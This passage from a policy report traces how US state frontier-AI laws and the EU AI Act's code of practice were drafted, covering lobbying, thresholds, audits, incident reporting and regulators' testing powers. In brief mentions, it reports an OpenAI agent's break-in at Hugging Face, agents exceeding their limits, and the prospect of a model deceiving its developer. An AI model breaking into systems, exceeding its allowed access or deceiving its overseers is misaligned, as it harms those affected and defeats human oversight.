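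One developer's requests account for much of what the amendments changed, though critics quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* thought the amendments had weakened the bill at the direction of technology companies. Most of that developer's competitors were not satisfied. Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill when it passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that the bill still had substantial problems.

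### Newsom's veto

The final votes were 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted enforceable rules grounded in evidence about what AI systems could do.

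Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later. That law has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If SB 1047 gave the public a false sense of security by ignoring small developers, so does SB 53. The larger difference is that SB 53 does not ban any releases, require outside audits or create a new regulator.

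Astral Codex Ten attributes the veto to wealthy technology investors, above all Ron Conway, a donor who had helped Newsom defeat a recall attempt in 2021. Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, but this account comes from the losing side and does not show that he changed Newsom's mind. The poll is better evidence about salience. Most Californians supported the bill when asked, but Newsom evidently did not expect them to punish him for vetoing it.

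### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to study how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar joined Anthropic later. Li had written against SB 1047 and had a financial interest in the industry, having founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

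The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the main recommendations from the group's June 2025 report. The group said developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks and should have to report serious incidents, while users could report them voluntarily. It also said governments should be able to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace computing power with a better measure.

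The report argued that developers have the most complete information about their models, and it compared their position to that of tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. McCarty uses this kind of information asymmetry to explain why rules move toward a firm's preferences, while the working group treated it as a reason to make firms publish what they know.

Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the bill's sponsors matched its provisions to passages in the report and said other parts followed the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores how much developers disclose. University researchers therefore supplied a good deal of the bill's structure.

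In September 2025, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents, mainly trade associations. They removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered, and the state's technology department will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year. This fits Lavertu's suggestion that organized groups sometimes want details in a statute, where an agency cannot change them. Legislators kept formal control over coverage partly because the industry preferred it.

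SB 53 also gave Anthropic several things it had failed to get in 2024. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested. The law does not protect contractors as whistleblowers or require cloud companies to identify their customers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

But in its second letter on SB 1047, Anthropic also warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It recommended stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 requires disclosure but adds no such liability, so California required less of developers than one of them had proposed. Technical staff's knowledge does not explain that gap. The veto and the trade associations' opposition are likelier explanations.

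### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the two measures as similar. New York's version was stricter in places. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text much closer to California's.

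Illinois borrowed even more directly from California. In the version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's law almost word for word in its definition of catastrophic risk and in the ten subjects that a safety framework must address. The bill reached the House on May 21, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, and *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports a unanimous House vote six days later. Copying a tested text probably made the subject's complexity less of an obstacle because, in terms of the delegation model, California had already done much of the work of learning about it.

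Illinois legislators made one important choice of their own by adding a yearly audit. They had other approaches to choose from. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined audits with child protection plans for chatbots. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have excused developers from one of its requirements if they accepted the European Union's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

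| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
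| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | No special protection | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

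SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $30 million for a first violation involving a model that used $300 million worth of computation. The three signed laws allow up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to their main duties.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. California's amendments narrowed several categories to events that cause actual harm. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, California's law would have required a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own staff would have been the first to judge whether it had. The Illinois bill uses the same categories, so a 72-hour deadline alone would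 not have changed whether a report was required.

The three states' laws may affect developers everywhere. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and companies seldom build a separate frontier model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

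### Where the main provisions came from

| Provision | First known source | Developers' position | Change before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Biden's 2023 order, for the threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Anthropic wanted an agency to have the power to raise the threshold | California raised its revenue cut-off fivefold |
| Safety framework | Companies' voluntary frameworks, starting in 2023 | Anthropic wanted companies to decide the content | California limited the duty to large developers and simplified it |
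| Incident reporting | SB 1047 | Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours | California dropped some events that cause no harm |
| Whistleblower protection | California employment law, which SB 1047 extended | Anthropic wanted to leave out contractors | California left them out |
| Audits | Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate, then SB 1047 | Anthropic feared badly designed audits would miss the main safety issues | California and New York dropped audits from early drafts; Illinois enacted them |
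| Penalties | SB 1047 | Anthropic opposed most penalties before any harm had occurred | California and New York cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million |

Of these six provisions, the framework came most directly from developers' technical staff, and it contains most of the technical content. Legislators, advocates and officials supplied most of the means of enforcing it. The main sign of companies' influence on those means is how much weaker the means became.

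Employees also influenced the debate against their employers' wishes. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 opens with a June 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". OpenAI opposed the bill two months later. The employees wanted the right to warn outsiders about what they knew, and the legislatures of all three states considered ways to protect that right.

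### What a framework duty requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no standard for most of them. According to the Assembly committee, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Read literally, that wording would let a developer meet one requirement by stating that it does not use outside evaluators.

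Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how this divides the decisions.

| Question | What the law fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from specified causes | Which warning signs to look for |
| When is a model dangerous? | The developer must describe its thresholds | The thresholds themselves, such as where Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 begins |
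| How does anyone find out? | The developer must describe how it assesses models | The tests, the scores and how hard to try |
| What happens then? | The developer must describe its safeguards | The safeguards for each level |
| Can the framework change? | The developer must review it yearly and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | What to change and when; Anthropic requires its board's approval |

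Suppose a company's framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 on a toxin test. If the company releases a model that scores 65, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But if the company first raises the cut-off to 70 and publishes the change with a reason, it can lawfully release the same model, even if the reason doesn't satisfy a regulator.

SB 53 still prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that published a cut-off of 60 and secretly used 70 would break the law. Zhu's findings on unexplained revisions suggest that problems with disclosure could be common.

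The wording of a framework now also has legal consequences. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise made only in the voluntary policy may therefore not bind the company under SB 53.

A company that writes its own safety framework can also be the first to interpret it, as a dispute over OpenAI shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. If a statute were ambiguous in this way, a court would decide what the legislature meant.

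### Enforceable duties, or a law that asks for what companies already did?

On one reading, legislators took practices that companies could abandon at any time and made them compulsory. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that some developers had no framework, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. The signed laws address all three problems. They probably change the behavior of careless companies more than that of Anthropic or OpenAI, which already had frameworks.

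On the other reading, companies obtained a law that ratifies what they were already doing. The sponsors of SB 53 said much the same when they were trying to win votes, in a letter that called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also acknowledge the limits of disclosure. They state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the act doesn't impose a general duty to take it.

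The comparison with SB 1047 supports the more critical reading. A company that faithfully followed a bad protocol could still have violated SB 1047, because a court could find that it had not taken reasonable care, whereas a company that faithfully follows a bad framework complies with SB 53. Defenders of SB 53 could reply that this difference is smaller than it looks. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a supporter of the earlier bill describes it too as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. But the earlier bill's duty of care let someone other than the developer judge whether the policy was good enough.

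Requiring developers to keep their promises can also discourage them from making firm ones. A developer risks a penalty if it writes "we will not release a model that scores above 60", but very little if it writes "we will consider the score". Leitner and Yilmaz found a similar effect in their model of banking, where a bank that expected close monitoring chose to learn less. If the effect is strong for AI, making frameworks enforceable could make them less demanding.

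The Illinois audit partly supports the more favorable reading. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. In the Senate's version of the bill, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the act's requirements, and the developer then publishes the report with redactions. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

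The auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, not whether the plan would prevent a disaster. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits measure companies against "their own standards". In the toxin example, an auditor would catch a company that ignored a score of 65, but might have nothing to report about a company whose test was too easy to produce such a score.

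The evidence so far therefore supports the critical reading on how to measure risk and the favorable reading on honesty. Legislators made it illegal for a large developer to have no plan, hide its plan or ignore it. They left developers to decide what counts as dangerous, and Illinois did not change that.

### What enforcement records could show

California expected to need eight staff to enforce SB 53, at a cost of about $2 million a year. The Senate's analysis lists attorneys, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries, with some money for outside consultants. This team could check whether a company had published a document on time, but would find it harder to show that a company had run its own dangerous-capability test badly.

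The strongest evidence that the law binds developers to their own frameworks would be a penalty against one that released a model its framework forbade. If the attorney general penalized only late or missing documents, the law would look more like a paperwork requirement.

Revisions to developers' frameworks matter as much as penalties. Researchers could compare each change to a threshold with the next model's test scores. If developers repeatedly loosened a threshold just before a model would have crossed it, and no state objected, companies would have kept control despite the law. If they instead delayed models or added safeguards, the frameworks would be working as legislators intended. Researchers should also check whether frameworks became vaguer after the laws took effect, especially at companies that had previously made specific promises.

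A lack of penalties could mean that companies were obeying, that officials were not looking, or that the frameworks required too little for companies to violate them. California's records may not help much to tell these apart, because the yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports that the state must publish from January 2027 will not name companies. Illinois should produce better evidence after its audits begin in 2028, because outsiders will be able to read what each auditor found, though redactions could still hide the details of the tests.

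Legislators may also write more of the content themselves. In August 2024, Anthropic suggested that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, a period that began in August 2026, once the industry had established which practices worked. If developers oppose detailed rules when good tests exist, lack of knowledge will no longer be a convincing reason to let developers write their own.

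## Can regulators write detailed rules without depending on developers? The European Union

California, New York and Illinois left developers to decide which tests to run and which results count as dangerous. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest in involving others in these decisions. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Outside experts then wrote a code that explains how to meet those duties, and a regulator can test the models itself.

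The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, amend the proposals and must agree on a final text.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It would have banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. It had no rules for a model without a particular use. In December 2022, national governments agreed that the Commission should work out duties for general-purpose systems later.

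OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, and Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. In June 2023 it voted to make developers of such models test them, reduce foreseeable risks and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. About 150 executives responded with an open letter asking for laxer rules (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, *AI regulation in the European Union*, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Byte by byte* (2023) that technology companies had disproportionate access to EU officials that year, often at the top level.

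In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for these models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. France and Germany hoped their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American companies. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, opposition from member states badly disrupted the negotiations.

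Negotiators reached a deal in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are binding and carry fines, which the three governments had opposed. But the Act leaves the methods for meeting them to a voluntary code of practice, which keeps part of the governments' idea.

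Public attention to ChatGPT helps explain why legislators created the duties. They left the methods to a code partly because the subject was difficult and partly because some governments wanted to protect their own companies.

### Who controls the threshold

Parliament and the Council did write one technical number into the Act. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order and the US state laws. Unlike the American threshold, this one was probably low enough to cover GPT-4, which was already on sale.

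The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also place a single model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class if the model is as capable as those above it. If better training methods produced a GPT-4 equivalent with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission could cover it without asking legislators to amend the Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, US officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

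The European Commission still relies on developers to tell it when a model has crossed the threshold. Developers estimate the computation themselves and notify the Commission through a secure platform. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

### How outside experts wrote the code

The Commission had created an AI Office to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code.

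| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2024 | The AI Office opens the process with nearly 1,000 participants |
| October 23, 2024 | Model developers attend a separate workshop |
| November 14, 2024 | The chairs publish a first draft |
| December 19, 2024 | Second draft |
| March 11, 2025 | Third draft |
| July 10, 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code |
| August 2025 | The Commission and a board of member states' representatives approve it |

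The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the dates of the early meetings, and EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports the approval.

The backgrounds of six of the original nine chairs and vice-chairs for safety show where the expertise came from. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, led the group on technical safeguards. One of his deputies, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped found the British government's AI institute. Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna, led the work on assessing risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the work on company governance. Schaake's deputies were Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Position*. They did not need a developer to explain the subject, but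 they belonged to the small community of specialists that had supplied earlier ideas for frontier regulation, and some had worked closely with company staff.

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to sign the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

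Lawyers and researchers describe what companies gain by signing the code differently. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty but creates no formal presumption of conformity. The law firm's reading is closer to the Act, which reserves that presumption for official European standards.

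The experts drafting the code needed companies to sign it, which gave the companies some leverage. Someone from a civil society group, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, said that the code would be "a joke" if developers did not sign it, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get their signatures. Even experts who know as much as a company may accept a weaker rule if they need the company's consent.

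### Outside assessment, draft by draft

The provision on independent assessment determines whether anyone other than the developer must test a model before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Its request appears in *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

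By the third draft, developers had to obtain an outside assessment unless they qualified for an exemption. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, complained that the draft gave companies ample room to avoid assessment on the grounds that they had internal expertise or that a model was "similarly safe" to another. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft made it harder for companies to exempt themselves than the second had.

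Industry groups wanted a weaker provision. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that some called the outside assessments burdensome. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the German register, recommended that the drafters make the assessments optional and encourage them only if a model posed new risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and qualified assessors were available. It argued that few such assessors existed and that the science of testing was still at an early stage.

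The final code kept the requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless it is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Internal expertise is not one of the exceptions. Developers must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and a version with few safeguards.

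On this provision, the experts moved away from the industry paper's position and toward that of the nonprofits. The sequence does not show whose comments persuaded them, and they may have preferred a strict rule all along.

The exemption for comparably safe models still leaves an important decision to developers. Suppose a company has an approved model that scores 52 on a toxin test, where anything above 60 counts as dangerous. Its next model scores 53, and the company argues that the two are comparably safe. If a longer test with better tools would give the old model 58 and the new one 71, the exemption would let the more dangerous model avoid the assessment that could reveal the difference. The AI Office would have to notice the problem from the company's report or run a test itself.

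### Which risks developers must examine

The list of risks changed in the opposite direction. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks, which they only had to consider. *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for assessing the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional, and the third draft made it optional.

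There is also a legal explanation. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by CDT, a civil liberties group, the drafters seemed to read the Act as covering only risks caused by a model's most advanced capabilities. A hiring model can discriminate without being especially capable, and CDT considers that reading too narrow because the Act itself mentions harmful bias. Legislators who had negotiated the Act agreed. Seven of them protested that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of Parliament call it undemocratic to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed in a law.

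| Request | Who made it | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Require independent outside assessment | Future of Life Institute | Required, with two exemptions |
| Make outside assessment optional | Industry paper on the third draft | Not adopted |
| Make harmful manipulation an optional risk | Industry paper on the third draft | Not adopted |
| Make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk | Google and Microsoft | Not among the four risks that every signatory must examine |

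ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that promotes responsible AI, lists those four risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide that a model does not pose them. The companies therefore won on discrimination, where their request matched the drafters' reading of the law, and lost on two requests that would have weakened the core safety duties.

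### Complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting through interviews and leaked lobbying papers. They found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organizations to take part but invited only model developers to special workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invited developers.

Other participants joined crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones should be answered. Sources told the investigators that organizers sometimes avoided controversial questions and did not share minutes from the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled officials saying at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

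Near the end, the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access, including an exclusive look at the latest text, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

Campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants who supported the AI Office. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), two groups announce a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. The consultants organized meetings and summarized comments, so they could have influenced what the chairs read, but the investigators did not show that they changed a provision. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict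 of interest.

The Commission denied favoritism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with holding workshops only for developers. A better defense is that the code needed input from the companies that would have to follow it, and that the Act did not require the AI Office to invite civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations still considered the third draft too burdensome.

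Companies clearly had better opportunities to argue their case. But unequal access is weaker evidence of influence than changes to the text, and the texts show that companies lost some of those arguments.

### What the regulator can find out for itself

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the US state laws.

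The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials can examine a model. They can demand its weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the company can't see the examiners' questions and train later models to answer them well. The British and American institutes get access only if developers agree.

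In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that its developer has broken the law. This lets it act before it fully understands a risk, as the Trump administration did with export controls in June 2026.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research know how frontier companies work partly because of their agreements with those companies. That knowledge makes them useful evaluators, but the agreements may count against them when the Commission judges their independence.

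The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

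In September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their limits, Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements alone. The Commission was also in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the work.

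The AI Office will need many more skilled people to use all these powers. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technical specialists. The office has tried to make up for the shortage by hiring contractors, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to develop tests for systemic risks.

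The agency can also learn from people inside the companies. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and others can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel. An anonymous engineer is a source that McCarty's model does not include, although the knowledge still comes from the developer's technical staff.

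### The private standards bodies

The experts' code may not last. Under the Act, developers can rely on it until the EU adopts a harmonized standard. Companies that follow such a technical standard are legally presumed to comply. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that European standards bodies write these standards. The two main bodies for AI are CEN and CENELEC. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch describes the code as a bridge to standards, which the site expected from August 2027.

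CEN and CENELEC are private organizations whose committees consist largely of volunteers, and companies can afford to send more of them. Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominated the two organizations' AI work. The committees know how to write precise requirements for machines and toys, but Corporate Europe Observatory objects in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonized standards for fundamental rights, which raise hard questions about values as well as measurement.

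So far the committees have worked mainly on standards for high-risk systems, and delays in those standards were one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. If the committees later write a standard for general-purpose models, they could keep the code's requirement for outside assessment or replace it with something developers find easier to meet. The Commission can refuse to recognize a standard, but it would then have to keep the code or write common requirements itself.

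### What research on influence has found

Tallberg and colleagues studied what companies and other groups wanted before the Commission proposed the Act. They analyzed 505 of the 1,216 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation, leaving out private citizens, organizations outside the EU and respondents they could not identify. About 40% of the 505 came from businesses. Respondents rated six concerns about AI and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 to 5.

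| Group | Concern about AI | Importance of strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

These averages come from a statistical model. Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies scored 4.06 on strictness and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI industries, which fits the later resistance from France and Germany.

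The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release and asked about AI in general. Supporting human oversight in principle is easier than accepting a particular test for a product about to go on sale. The study also measured only what respondents wanted, not whether they got it.

Lake's master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), came closer to measuring outcomes. Lake used a set of rules to code sentences by theme in 326 position papers from the same consultation, and an algorithm to sort the papers into six groups by their priorities. Lake then measured how closely each group's priorities matched the Commission's 2020 policy paper and the final Act.

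The group that stressed low burdens and legal certainty, about 70% of which were companies and business associations, lost the most ground between the two documents. Groups that stressed rights lost less, and groups that wrote about oversight, standards and risk assessment lost the least. Lake concludes that lawmaking favors ideas that officials can turn into enforceable duties, whoever proposes them.

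This counts against the idea that companies dictated the Act, but it does not show that they lacked influence. Many companies belonged to the group that wrote about standards and risk assessment, which was the largest of the six. A law also contains more language about oversight than a policy paper does, even if nobody lobbies for it. Lake acknowledges that the method cannot show why the text changed. Because the position papers date from 2020, they do not cover the fight over general-purpose models.

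The political scientist Ben Crum argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) that the Act relies on procedures and leaves much open because AI's risks are so uncertain. Delegation theory would predict this. His *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act* examines coverage of the Act in a leading newspaper in each of Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland. It looks at how much attention the Act received, which concerns and political actors featured, and whether a country's AI industry or existing regulators explain the differences between countries. If the newspapers covered deepfakes heavily and model testing very little, that would suggest that public attention reached the Act as a whole but not its hardest technical decisions.

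### Independent knowledge or company practice?

Critics of the code think it mostly restated what companies already did. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warns that it could merely legitimize existing practices. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thought the third draft drew largely on those practices and on companies' international commitments. The final code's central duty is to write and follow a safety framework, as several companies already did. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the code, common features of company policies and California's law in one model document, which suggests that their requirements don't differ greatly.

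But the experts did more than copy the companies. They required independent assessment, which companies wanted to be optional, and they kept manipulation on the list of required risks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the final code came out. DeepMind linked the change to its own research, so the timing does not prove that the code caused it, but the code's requirement came first and so was not copied from DeepMind's framework.

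The balance differs across the five decisions in a rule.

| Decision | Who takes it in the EU |
|---|---|
| Headline duty | Parliament and the Council |
| Who is covered | Parliament and the Council set the threshold; the Commission can change it |
| How to measure risk | The experts' code sets minimum requirements; developers choose the tests and danger levels |
| Who judges compliance | Independent evaluators assess models; the AI Office decides and can run its own tests |
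| Who may revise the rule | The Commission can update the code or recognize a standard in its place |

Outsiders have much more control over how developers must assess and report risk in the EU than under the US state laws, but that control is weaker over the tests themselves. Under the European Commission's code (2025), appropriate measures by signatories will often have to match at least the state of the art. This stops a developer from using a test that everyone knows is outdated. But if developers invent most new tests, they also do much to define the state of the art.

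The evidence so far suggests that the experts helped the EU judge independently what to demand of developers, but have not yet given it an independent way to measure whether a model is dangerous. Researchers could test the claim about independent judgment by checking whether each measure in the code appeared in company frameworks published before drafting began in September 2024. Measures that no company had adopted, and that developers opposed, would be the best evidence of the experts' own contribution.

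The AI Office's evaluations would show whether it has knowledge and power independent of developers. Suppose a developer reports a toxin score of 52 and the office, using a test it designed or commissioned from independent scientists, gets 71. If the office then forces the developer to add safeguards, it has both. If it only repeats the developer's test and gets 52 again, it has confirmed the result but still relies on the developer's judgment about how to test. How often the office rejects a claim that a new model is "similarly safe" would also indicate its independence, though the public will learn this only if the Commission publishes its reasons.

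## What happens when attention is high and the subject is simpler? Sexual deepfakes and chatbots for children

Frontier AI laws attract considerable attention and involve very difficult tests, so they cannot be used to separate the effects of attention and complexity. Sexual deepfakes and chatbots for children have also drawn intense attention, but the harm is easier to see and much of the remedy is easier to write. If complexity is the reason legislators leave technical content to developers, they should have written more of these rules themselves.

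### Citizen groups and utility bills

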